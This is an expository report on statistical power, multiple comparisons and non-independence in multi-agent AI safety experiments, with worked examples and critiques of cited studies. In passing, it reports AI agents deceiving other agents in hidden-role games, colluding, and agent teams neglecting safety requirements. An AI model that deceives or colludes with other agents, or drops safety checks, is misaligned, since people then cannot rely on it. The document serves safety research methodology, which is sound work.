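# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in multi-agent AI safety experiments

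## What a multi-agent safety experiment measures

A multi-agent AI safety experiment puts several AI agents into a shared game, market, team or simulation and records harmful behavior, such as deceiving one another, colluding or neglecting a safety requirement. Each agent is a language model that can act by sending messages, running code or casting votes. Agents given the same task twice often behave differently, so researchers need statistics to tell a real effect from luck. The two most important statistical topics here are power and multiple comparisons. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The problem of multiple comparisons is that a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck alone.

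Researchers test agents in groups because some hazards appear only when agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among these hazards, and argues that single-agent tests cannot predict them.

One common design is a game with hidden roles. In Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players without being identified. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o play 35 games, with two as mafia and eight as bystanders. Another model then read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and guessed who the mafia were. Less accurate guesses meant better deception. The model correctly named at least one mafia player in 52% of these transcripts, compared with 59% of transcripts of games between people.

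Other experiments score what a team produces. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of one manager and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score is the share of septic patients in a test set that the program selects for treatment. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the teams scored about 59 percentage points lower on average than a single agent given the same job.

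In this report, a game is one complete, separately started interaction among a set of agents, whether they are playing Mafia or writing software. Researchers also call it a run, an episode or a simulation. The scenario is the task, rules and starting facts of a game. An arm is one experimental condition, such as the team or the single agent, and an outcome is one quantity that researchers measure in a game.

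### The levels of the data

The 35 Mafia games contain roughly 9,400 utterances by 350 players, all under one scenario and all from one model. The study's size can therefore be counted in messages, agents, games, scenarios or models. The 52% is based on yet another unit, 111 transcripts, because Kao and colleagues scored each game once for every day of play it reached, using the transcript up to that day.

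An outcome can exist for a group of agents without existing for each agent. The nine agents working on the sepsis program produce one program with one safety score, which is clearly a single observation. Observations are easier to miscount in a deception game. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one, the "death room", that loses its visitors a point. Only one agent knows which room is the bad one. Three judge models label every message, and a fixed rule combines the labels with the agents' moves to classify the informed agent's conduct, which gives one deception result per game. The games also supply data on the other three agents. In the 79 games where the informed agent behaved honestly, 237 agents could heed or doubt the warning, and 44% of the doubters entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Those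 237 agents were in groups of three that heard the same warning and read each other's replies, so they can't be treated as independent observations.

The levels are not always nested. All agents in a sepsis team run on the same model, so each game belongs to one model. In *Four Bridges*, every game mixes four of the eight models under test, so a single game provides data on four models. Each model is the informed agent in 49 of the 392 games and an uninformed one in another 147.

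### A running example

The worked examples use an invented study that tests five models on one scenario. Each model plays ten games in a team arm, where a manager divides the work, and ten in a baseline arm, where the agents face the same task without a manager. Each game has eight agents. The researchers record six outcomes, including the share of agents that deceive and the share that skip a required check. Each model has 80 agent records per arm, but they come from only 10 games. Comparing the two arms for every model on every outcome takes 30 tests.

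Suppose an experiment tests one model and measures one outcome, the share of agents that deceive. Each game has eight agents, and the number of deceivers is 5, 0, 7, 4, 2, 8, 3, 6, 1 and 4 in the team games, and 2, 0, 4, 1, 3, 2, 0, 5, 1 and 2 in the baseline games. The mean share is 50% for the teams and 25% for the baseline.

Ten fresh team games would give a somewhat different mean. The standard error estimates how far such means typically stray from the true long-run average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the questions of a benchmark, which he treats as draws from an unseen, infinite supply. Here the draws are games. With $n$ games, scores $s_i$ and mean $\bar{s}$,

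$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}{n-1}}$$

which comes to 10.2 percentage points for the teams and 6.5 for the baseline. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval: 30% to 70% for the teams, 12% to 38% for the baseline. (With ten games, 1.96 is a little too small, a point that matters later.) The 95% describes the method. Over many studies whose assumptions hold, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true value, while any particular interval either contains it or does not.

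For a yes-or-no outcome in each game, the standard error formula simplifies to approximately $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, which gives unreliable intervals near 0% and 100%. In *Four Bridges*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of its 49 games as the informed agent. The short formula would give an interval of roughly −1% to 13%. Casey and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, and reported 2% to 17%.

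Comparing the two arms starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The observed difference is 25 points. Its standard error combines those of the two arms, $\sqrt{10.2^2+6.5^2}\approx 12.1$, so the difference lies 2.07 standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. Here it is about 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Significance has to be tested on the difference itself, because two arms can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as these do between 30% and 38%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists inferring no significant difference from overlapping intervals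 among 25 common misreadings.

A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, a cut-off of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% of the tests in which the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when there is a real effect. Power is the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. If teams deceived 25 percentage points more often, and the standard error of the difference were 12.1 points, the test would reach significance only about 54% of the time, even though the effect is large. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at the customary target of 80% power, two identical studies of a real effect will disagree about significance in 32% of cases, and readers will probably think the results conflict.

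A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% probability of being true, although people with training in statistics often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers. For multi-agent work, the words "every other assumption" in the definition matter most. A p-value can be small because the null hypothesis is false, but also because the analyst wrongly treated the observations as independent, or because someone picked that result out of many for being small.

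### Two questions about the numbers

Independence is the easier of the two to overlook. The calculation above used ten games per arm. If an analyst used the 80 agent records instead, the means and the 25-point difference would stay the same, but the standard error would fall from 12.1 points to 7.4 and the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.0007. The effective number of observations depends on how alike agents in the same game tend to be, which statisticians express as the intraclass correlation.

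The 52% and 59% in the Mafia study come from 111 transcripts of GPT-4o games and 87 transcripts of 28 human games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, and the difference is just over 6. On this measure, the data do not establish that GPT-4o hides better than people do.

The study also has thirty chances of a false positive, because it tests six outcomes for each of five models. If the team arrangement has no effect on any of them, thirty tests at the 0.05 level will still produce 1.5 significant results on average. The p-value of 0.04 is therefore much weaker evidence as the smallest of thirty than it would be from a single test. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and how to limit it depends on which tests belong in the set.

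### Four scopes of claim

Even a carefully counted result can be read broadly or narrowly. "Half of the agents deceived" could describe the ten games that the researchers ran, the scenario, a class of scenarios, or AI agents in general. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) argues that many claims in psychology cover a wider set of possible observations than the statistical tests behind them, because researchers treat their participants, but not their stimuli, tasks or sites, as a sample from something larger. Researchers who run multi-agent experiments can easily make the same mistake by treating only their games as a sample.

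A claim about what happened in these games can be wrong if the games were scored incorrectly. Scoring the same games again helps check for such errors, but running more games does not. Casey and colleagues checked their scoring in two ways. Their three judge models led to the same category in 346 of 392 games, and three people who classified a sample of 24 games agreed with the automatic result 85% of the time on average.

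A claim about this scenario concerns what would happen if the same agents played it repeatedly. It requires more separately started games, and it is the claim that an ordinary confidence interval over games supports. Srinivasan and colleagues ran about 30 games for each combination of model and arm, whereas Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game. But even a thousand games of one scenario only measure behavior in that scenario, which can be narrow. In *Four Bridges*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 deceived in all 49 of its games as the informed agent, and the 95% interval had a lower bound of 93%. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without changing the rooms or the payoffs, the rate fell to 18%. The original interval was correct, but it applied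 only to the original prompt.

To support a claim about a class of scenarios, such as software tasks that set safety against cost, researchers have to sample different scenarios from that class. Repeated runs of one scenario cannot show how much scenarios differ, which is the variation that random scenario effects represent in a statistical model. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, separating accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population. Results in *Aligning AI Teams* depended heavily on the scenario. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent of any model on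 the sepsis task, 59 points, and the smallest on a news-recommendation task, 3 points. The two tasks' safety scores measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps are not strictly comparable, but the reversal in rank makes it hard to generalize about how that model behaves in teams.

Claims about AI agents in general require experiments repeated across models as well as scenarios. They probably also require different combinations of models, since *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, reports that results vary with the pairing. Models are hard to sample because there are few of them, several come from the same developer, and the population of interest usually includes models that do not exist yet. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models, all from Anthropic, which they name as a limitation. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*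 (2026), a study of how agents use material from subordinates, reports intervals that account for the choice of cases, and states that it treats the models as a fixed set rather than a sample from a population. This is close to what *Constraints on Generality (COG)* asks of all empirical papers in psychology, which is to state and justify the population a finding is meant to cover.

Measuring safety poses a further difficulty that testing more models would not remove. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the relevant situations are all those in which someone might realistically deploy an agent and it could do harm, and that a few strong deviations among them may be enough to change the verdict on the agent. Even a precise average over sampled scenarios can miss these deviations.

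## Why agents in the same game are not independent

Counting 80 agent records instead of ten games made the result of the running example look far stronger without any additional games. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert defined it in 1984 as testing for a treatment effect when the researchers applied the treatment only once, however many samples they took, or when the "replicates are not statistically independent". *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) describes it more simply as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In its example, ten rats take a coordination test on three consecutive days, which yields thirty measurements but only ten independent samples.

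Either half of Hurlbert's definition of pseudoreplication can apply to multi-agent work. A researcher who runs one game per arm, with a hundred agents in each, has not replicated the treatment, and no analysis can make up for that. Ten games per arm do replicate it, and if the analyst mistakenly counts the 80 agents in those games as the sample size, reanalyzing the same data can correct the error.

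The unit of replication is the smallest unit that researchers can treat as an independent repetition of the experiment. They can find it by looking for the level at which the experiment starts afresh. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". In the running example, each game starts separately and the researchers assign whole games to arms, so the game is the unit. The agents, rounds and messages inside a game are repeated observations of that unit.

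The unit of analysis also depends on the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats the session as the unit when researchers run one model repeatedly, because all responses in a session share a conversation. When researchers compare models, it treats the model as the unit. A study of five models therefore has only five units for a claim about models in general, however many games each model plays.

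Biologists have known about pseudoreplication for decades and still commit it. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) reports that in some fields more than half of published experiments contain it. Researchers can also be too quick to allege it. *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* defends natural experiments and other messy ecological data against the charge, and at least one of its authors admits to having made it too readily as a reviewer. Recording eight agents per game is still reasonable, because the extra agents usually add some information.

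### What correlated records are worth

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written $\rho$, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, here two agents in the same game. At an ICC of 0, learning that one agent deceived does not change the odds that another agent in that game did, while at an ICC of 1, all eight agents in a game always act alike. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines the ICC as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and the two definitions agree when the ICC is positive.

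The cost of this correlation follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are $k$ games with $m$ agents each, every record has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two records from the same game have correlation $\rho$. The variance of one game's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, or $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Separate games are independent, so their variances simply add up. Dividing the sum by $(km)^2$ gives the variance of the overall mean:

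$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is what the variance would be if all the records were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the 80 records in one arm of the running example, with $m = 8$:

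| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error, relative to independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 47 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2.8 |

The invented data fall between these rows. If each agent in the team games had deceived independently with a probability of one half, the number of deceivers per game would have a standard deviation of 1.4. In the ten games it is 2.6, with one game at zero and another at eight. The usual estimate, from an analysis of variance, is an ICC of 0.31 for the teams and 0.11 for the baseline, so the 80 records per arm are worth about 25 and 46 independent ones. (Ten games are too few to estimate an ICC well, so these figures are rough.)

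Adding agents to each game cannot replace running more games. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches an upper limit of $k/\rho$. With ten games, that limit is 100 independent agents at an ICC of 0.1 and 20 at an ICC of 0.5. Large simulated societies are especially affected, because even a tiny correlation adds up over many pairs. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with an ICC of 0.01, where the correct standard error is about 1.04 times the naive one with 10 observations per cluster, but more than three times as large with 1,000.

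Analysts don't need to estimate the ICC to get the standard error right. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster and assumes only that the clusters are independent of each other. Let $n$ be the total number of records, SE the ordinary standard error over them, and $d_{ic}$ the score of agent $i$ in game $c$ minus the overall mean. Then

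$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}$$

Each term in the sum is the product of two agents' distances from the overall mean, where both agents are from the same game. If agents in the same game tend to be on the same side of the mean, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula. In the running example, the clustered standard error of the 25-point difference is 11.5 percentage points, compared with a naive standard error of 7.4.

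The earlier calculation, which used one share per game, gave 12.1. The clustered formula gives a slightly lower figure because it is meant for many clusters, and ten is few. When every game has the same number of agents, using one number per game is also simpler, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends it to students as a safe default.

Miller's examples are benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic models was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44, a ratio of about 3.05. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP's questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another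 reading test. The size of the correction therefore varies even among benchmarks of the same general kind, and has to be calculated for each one.

### Where the dependence comes from

Experimental economists distinguish between two kinds of session effects. Static effects are shared from the start, while dynamic effects develop as participants interact. Games between AI agents can have both.

The most obvious source of dependence is shared history. After the first few messages, every agent in a game is responding to a conversation that exists in no other game. If a manager's opening plan leaves out the required check, all the agents who read the plan are more likely to skip it. A small accident can thus change the whole game. For this reason, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated discussion forum 30 times, with identical settings and different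 random seeds, for 30 simulated days each time. It calculated confidence intervals over the 30 runs because it treated the differences between runs as part of what it had to measure.

Imitation makes agents in a group more alike. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents with assigned personas and opinions discussed a contested topic for ten rounds. The researchers paired each discussion with a solo run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. Final opinions varied less in the group than in the solo run in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the discussions, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. The solo agents' opinions also lost 44% of their variance on average, so the influence of other agents was not the only cause.

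Convergence alone does not produce a high ICC. If some discussions of a topic end with everyone in favor and others with everyone against, knowing one agent's opinion reveals the rest, and the ICC is close to 1. If the model's own leaning pulls every discussion to the same side, the agents in each game are just as alike, but so are the games. Hardly any variance is left between games, and the average opinion is easy to reproduce. The standard error depends on whether agents in one game deviate together from the results of the other games.

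Agents can fail to be independent without interacting, if they share a random input. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Nine agents, each with one job to finish, chose between server A, which could process six jobs, and server B, which could process two. They could not see each other's choices. Each prompt also contained a random number, with no instruction about what to do with it. In one condition all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received nine different ones. Both conditions had 24 groups and used the same 24 numbers, each shown to nine agents, so the set of 216 prompts was identical and only the grouping differed.

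OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose server A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 times with shared numbers and 158 times with distinct ones. But groups with shared numbers completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with distinct numbers. With a shared number, 17 groups sent all nine jobs to A, which left B idle, and the other seven sent nearly all their jobs to B. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar difference, averaging 5.50 jobs with shared numbers and 7.25 with distinct ones, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, whatever the number.

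The group counts that Ezaki and colleagues report for Sol imply an ICC of about 0.85 with shared numbers and about 0.02 with distinct ones. The 216 choices are therefore worth roughly 28 independent choices with shared numbers and 180 with distinct ones. The rate of choosing A is nearly identical in the two conditions, so an analyst who looked only at that rate would miss the differences in precision and in work done. Ezaki and colleagues based their tests on the 24 matched groups rather than the 216 agents.

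Copies of one model share all their weights, but their choices within a game need not be correlated. In many conditions of the same experiments, every agent in every group received an identical prompt. For these conditions, Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often the model made each choice and predicted the number of completed jobs as if the agents had chosen independently. Where choices varied at all, the predicted averages differed from the observed ones by only 0.056 jobs on average. This suggests that identical agents with identical inputs can act like independent draws from one distribution, although the check covers only average completions and not every feature of the joint behavior. Correlation within a game requires something that the agents in that game share and that differs between games, such as a role assignment, a map or an opening message.

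Rules can also make the correlation negative. If exactly one of eight agents can win, one agent's win means the other seven lose. The ICC is then $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.14, the lowest value possible for eight agents. The design effect is zero because the rules fix the share of winners at one in eight in every game, which leaves nothing to estimate. In team games such as Mafia, teammates win together, so their results are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with those of their opponents.

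Negative correlation between players' results makes averages over all the players more precise but comparisons between opponents less precise. Suppose two models play against each other and one of them must win. If their results were independent, the variance of the difference between their win rates would be the sum of the two variances. But each win for one model is a loss for the other, which doubles that variance and makes the standard error of the difference 1.4 times as large. An analyst who treats the results as independent will therefore overstate how well the data separate the two models.

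Negative estimates also occur in ordinary data. *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment*, a study of clinics in Mali, reports an ICC of −0.007 and a design effect of 0.58 for one of its measures. Some researchers replace such values with zero, as in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, on the ground that an ICC cannot be negative. This is true if the ICC is defined as a share of variance, but not if it is defined as a correlation. The replacement is conservative for an average over all agents, but in a competitive game it hides a real negative correlation that the design produces.

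When a single agent acts many times, its successive choices also depend on each other. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CogArena* with agents working alone. Four models completed ten behavioral experiments in a web browser, including repeated games and moral dilemmas, with ten sessions per model and experiment. Such an agent can see its past actions and easily settles into repeating them. Across the tests, the median correlation between one trial and the next was near zero, but the 90th percentile was 0.75 and the maximum was 0.93. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the tests that compared a proportion with chance, versus 1.6% for a script that pressed random keys.

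If the correlation between two trials shrinks by the same factor $\rho$ with every step between them, the effective number of trials is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When the correlation between consecutive trials is 0.75, 100 trials carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. At 0.93, they carry as much as fewer than four. Fernandez and colleagues used a formula to correct for this in some of their tests and checked their results with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples stretches of consecutive trials and so preserves the dependence within each stretch. The check changed 5.5% of 920 grades but did not change the ranking of the models. It also suggested that the formula overcorrects, because among the tests that used it, 26 grades went up and none went down. Serial dependence was severe in a minority of sessions but did not drive the overall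 conclusions.

Short sessions were at least as large a problem. One measure in *CogArena* is whether an agent prefers to spare people who are obeying the law, as human participants did in 68% of such dilemmas. Detecting a preference of that size with 80% power takes about fifty trials, but each session has six. With six trials, only a unanimous result is significant, and an agent with exactly the human preference would produce one about 10% of the time. Another measure, which Fernandez and colleagues removed, had four trials, too few for any result to be significant. Adding trials to a session helps less if the agent keeps repeating itself. Sessions also differ from one another. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model scored zero for human-like behavior in some sessions and above zero in others.

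Eight agents playing a 15-round game make 120 decisions, which are correlated across agents and over time. Reducing each game to one number before the analysis accounts for both kinds of correlation.

### An experiment with cloned agents

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether interaction makes agents dependent. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B-FP8 with the same system prompt and settings served on a committee that had to divide a budget. The budget was $10 million for community grants in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a manufacturing firm adapt to AI in the Riverton scenario. Half of the agents received a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other half received a private brief with a different set.

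Agents in the interacting arm then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, within two separate groups of four. Agents in the comparison arm had the same briefs but did not talk to each other. Each scenario had eight runs with interaction and five without.

The main outcome was personality drift, which had nothing to do with budgets. Each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that scores five traits, once before the game and once after. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores. Zheng and colleagues averaged the drift of the eight agents to get one number per run.

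In Greenfield the average drift was 1.680 with interaction and 0.762 without, a difference of 0.917. In Riverton the difference was 0.912. Both differences are small, about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point answer scale, but consistent. Every interacting run in Greenfield drifted more than every run without interaction, and in Riverton seven of eight did, with one tie. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those from all possible reassignments of runs to arms, gave exact p-values of 0.0008 for Greenfield, the smallest possible with 13 runs divided this way, and 0.0039 for Riverton.

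The effect remained when the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness in the model's answers turned off. They also tested five other models with three runs per arm. Averaged over the two scenarios, all five differences were positive but ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.1 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Zheng and colleagues also report an earlier analysis that treated each agent as a separate observation. It gave the same differences, since every run had eight agents, but with p-values below one in a million. The large main effect is statistically significant in both analyses, but a weaker one is significant only when counting agents. Comparing the interacting Riverton runs with three runs that had neither briefs nor conversations gives p = 0.002 when counting agents and 0.0545 when counting runs. The two analyses use different tests, so the choice of unit may not explain all of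 the difference in p-values.

A further control makes it less clear that social interaction caused the drift. In five runs per scenario, agents with the same briefs and the same number of model calls reasoned alone for the 30 rounds. Their drift was 1.450 in Greenfield and 1.425 in Riverton, which reproduces about three quarters of the difference between the two main arms. Social interaction added 0.230 and 0.200, neither of which was statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). Much of the drift seems to come from a long history of generated text, whether or not the agent has partners.

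The paper's title claims more than any of these comparisons can show, because a shift in the mean is not a correlation. If 30 rounds of conversation raised every agent's drift by one point in every run, the means would differ between the arms, but the agents would be as independent as before. Dependence requires agents in the same run to deviate together from their arm's average, which is what the ICC measures.

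The measured ICCs are modest and, contrary to the claim's prediction, were lower with interaction than without it. In Greenfield the ICC was −0.079 with interaction and 0.129 without it, and in Riverton it was 0.034 with interaction and 0.043 without. The largest design effect, 1.91, therefore came from agents that did not interact. These estimates are also very imprecise. If the true ICC were zero, an estimate from five runs of eight agents would have a standard error of about 0.09, and one from eight runs about 0.07, so all four values are compatible with no correlation. They also don't rule out a correlation large enough to matter. Of the 28 possible pairs of agents in an interacting run, 16 are in different groups and never talk, which could dilute any similarity among those that do.

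Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. This is good advice, but the reason is the experiment's design, not these ICCs. Agents that share a history can easily become correlated, and the Sol groups show how strong the correlation can get. An experiment with only a few runs cannot measure the ICC well enough to show that it is negligible. Analyzing runs instead of agents loses some power if the ICC is zero, mainly because the test has fewer units, but analyzing agents when the ICC is large can produce a false positive with a tiny p-value.

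The paper does not always follow this advice. In another test, each interacting agent predicted how one member of its own group and one member of the other group would divide the budget. In Greenfield, the average error was 4.18 percentage points for the agent's own group and 7.10 for the other group. This difference is unsurprising, since the agents had never talked to the other group. Zheng and colleagues report $p = 1.8\times10^{-8}$ with $n = 64$, which treats the eight agents in each of eight runs as independent. If each run counted as one observation, the same one-sided test could not give a p-value below 1/256, or about 0.004, even if the error were lower for the agents' own group in every run.

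## Scenarios, seeds and opponents shared between games

Reducing each game to one number accounts for dependence within games, but the numbers from separate games can still be correlated. Researchers usually reuse scenarios and random seeds, the numbers that fix the randomly drawn parts of a setup, such as a map or the agents' starting opinions. The same models often serve as opponents in many games, and one judge model usually scores them all. If a scenario gives agents an unusually strong incentive to deceive, every game that uses it will tend to have a high deception rate.

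The right correction depends on how the shared elements overlap. Each game has exactly one scenario, so games are nested in scenarios. Seeds and scenarios are often crossed, meaning that researchers play every scenario with every seed, so two games can share a scenario, a seed, both or neither. In nested data, an analyst can cluster at the highest shared level, because any two games that share a lower level are also in the same cluster. In crossed data, no single level captures all the correlation. For example, clustering by scenario misses the correlation between games that share only a seed.

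### Many games of few scenarios

Suppose researchers play $S$ scenarios with $R$ games each. The scenarios' long-run rates of harm differ, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the games of one scenario vary around its own rate with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The average of one scenario's games then has variance $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/R$, and averaging over $S$ independent scenarios divides this by $S$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SR}$$

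Running more games per scenario shrinks only the part that contains $R$.

Take a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agents in a game agree to skip a required check. Researchers play three scenarios 20 times each, the overall rate is 50%, and half of the variance lies between scenarios. The total variance is 0.25, so each component is 0.125, and the standard error comes to 20.9 percentage points. Sixty independent games would give 6.5 points. The 60 games are therefore worth about 6 independent ones, which also follows from the design effect for clusters of 20 games with an ICC of 0.5. Even unlimited games of these three scenarios would be worth no more than 6. Spreading the same 60 games over more scenarios helps a great deal:

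| Scenarios | Games per scenario | Effective number of independent games | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5.7 | 20.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, derive the same formula for benchmark tasks and recommend using every available task before repeating any. This is a little too strict for multi-agent experiments, because a new scenario usually takes more work than another run of an old one, and researchers need to run some scenarios at least twice to tell the two variances apart.

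The standard error of 20.9 points applies to a claim about the class of scenarios that the three represent. For a claim about these three scenarios only, the differences between them are not a source of error, because a repetition of the study would use the same three. The variance is then just $\sigma_w^2/(SR)$, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Statisticians call scenario effects random in the first case and fixed in the second. An analyst who ignores scenarios and treats the 60 games as one sample gets 6.5 points, which is wrong for both claims. The 20.9-point figure assumes that the scenarios resemble a random sample from their class. Researchers who keep only the scenarios in which a hazard appeared during piloting do not have such a sample, and no formula can correct for that.

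When both arms play the same scenarios, a scenario's general level cancels out of the difference between the arms. What remains is the variation in the effect itself. If the effect of the team arrangement varies between scenarios with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, and games vary equally in both arms, the difference has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{SR}$$

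*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 480 three-player matches, 48 in each of ten board games such as Splendor and Ark Nova. Each of the 12 participants combined a model with a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. A participant's score is the share of opponents that it outranks. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max scored 11.9 percentage points higher on average with the Qwen Code harness than with OpenCode, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 20.5. Zhang and colleagues calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling whole matches, which keeps the correlated results of the three players together. The paper states that they held the ten games fixed.

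Qwen Code's advantage varied between titles, from 42 points in The Castles of Burgundy to −33 in Ark Nova. Treating the ten titles as a sample of similar board games means calculating the standard error from the ten differences, which gives 7.2 points and an interval from about −4 to 28. The data support the claim that Qwen Code was better on average across these ten titles, but not the claim that it would be better across similar board games.

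### Why a high ICC can be good news or bad

The assumption that half of the variance lies between scenarios falls within the range measured on two benchmarks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The ICC between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across three difficulty levels and two OpenAI models. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models.

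In one of their results, GPT-4o with web search answered 22.7% of GAIA's 53 easiest questions correctly over 3,392 runs, with a reported interval of ±8.7 points. A simpler formula in the same paper, which treats all runs as independent, would give ±1.4 points. For estimating accuracy on questions of this kind, the 3,392 runs gave only about as much precision as 90 independent runs would.

Yet Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high ICC as good reliability. Both readings are correct. If runs of the same question nearly always agree, one run reliably shows what the agent does with that question, so a second run adds little information about the average over all questions. A high ICC therefore helps a researcher who wants to know which scenarios are dangerous, but a researcher who wants the average danger over a class of scenarios will need more scenarios.

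A low ICC is also weaker evidence of erratic behavior than Mustahsan and colleagues suggest. They attribute GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 on GAIA's hardest level to inconsistency, but the published figures imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.04 there, compared with 0.08 on the easiest level. GPT-4o was more consistent on the hardest level because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because its success rate hardly varied between questions. The same can easily happen with safety outcomes whose rates are near 0% or 100%.

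Estimates of the ICC also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. Nearly all of this drop occurs because the method uses the variance of the questions' averages as the variance between questions, without subtracting the noise that remains in each average. An estimator that subtracts this noise is a better choice for experiments with only a few games per scenario.

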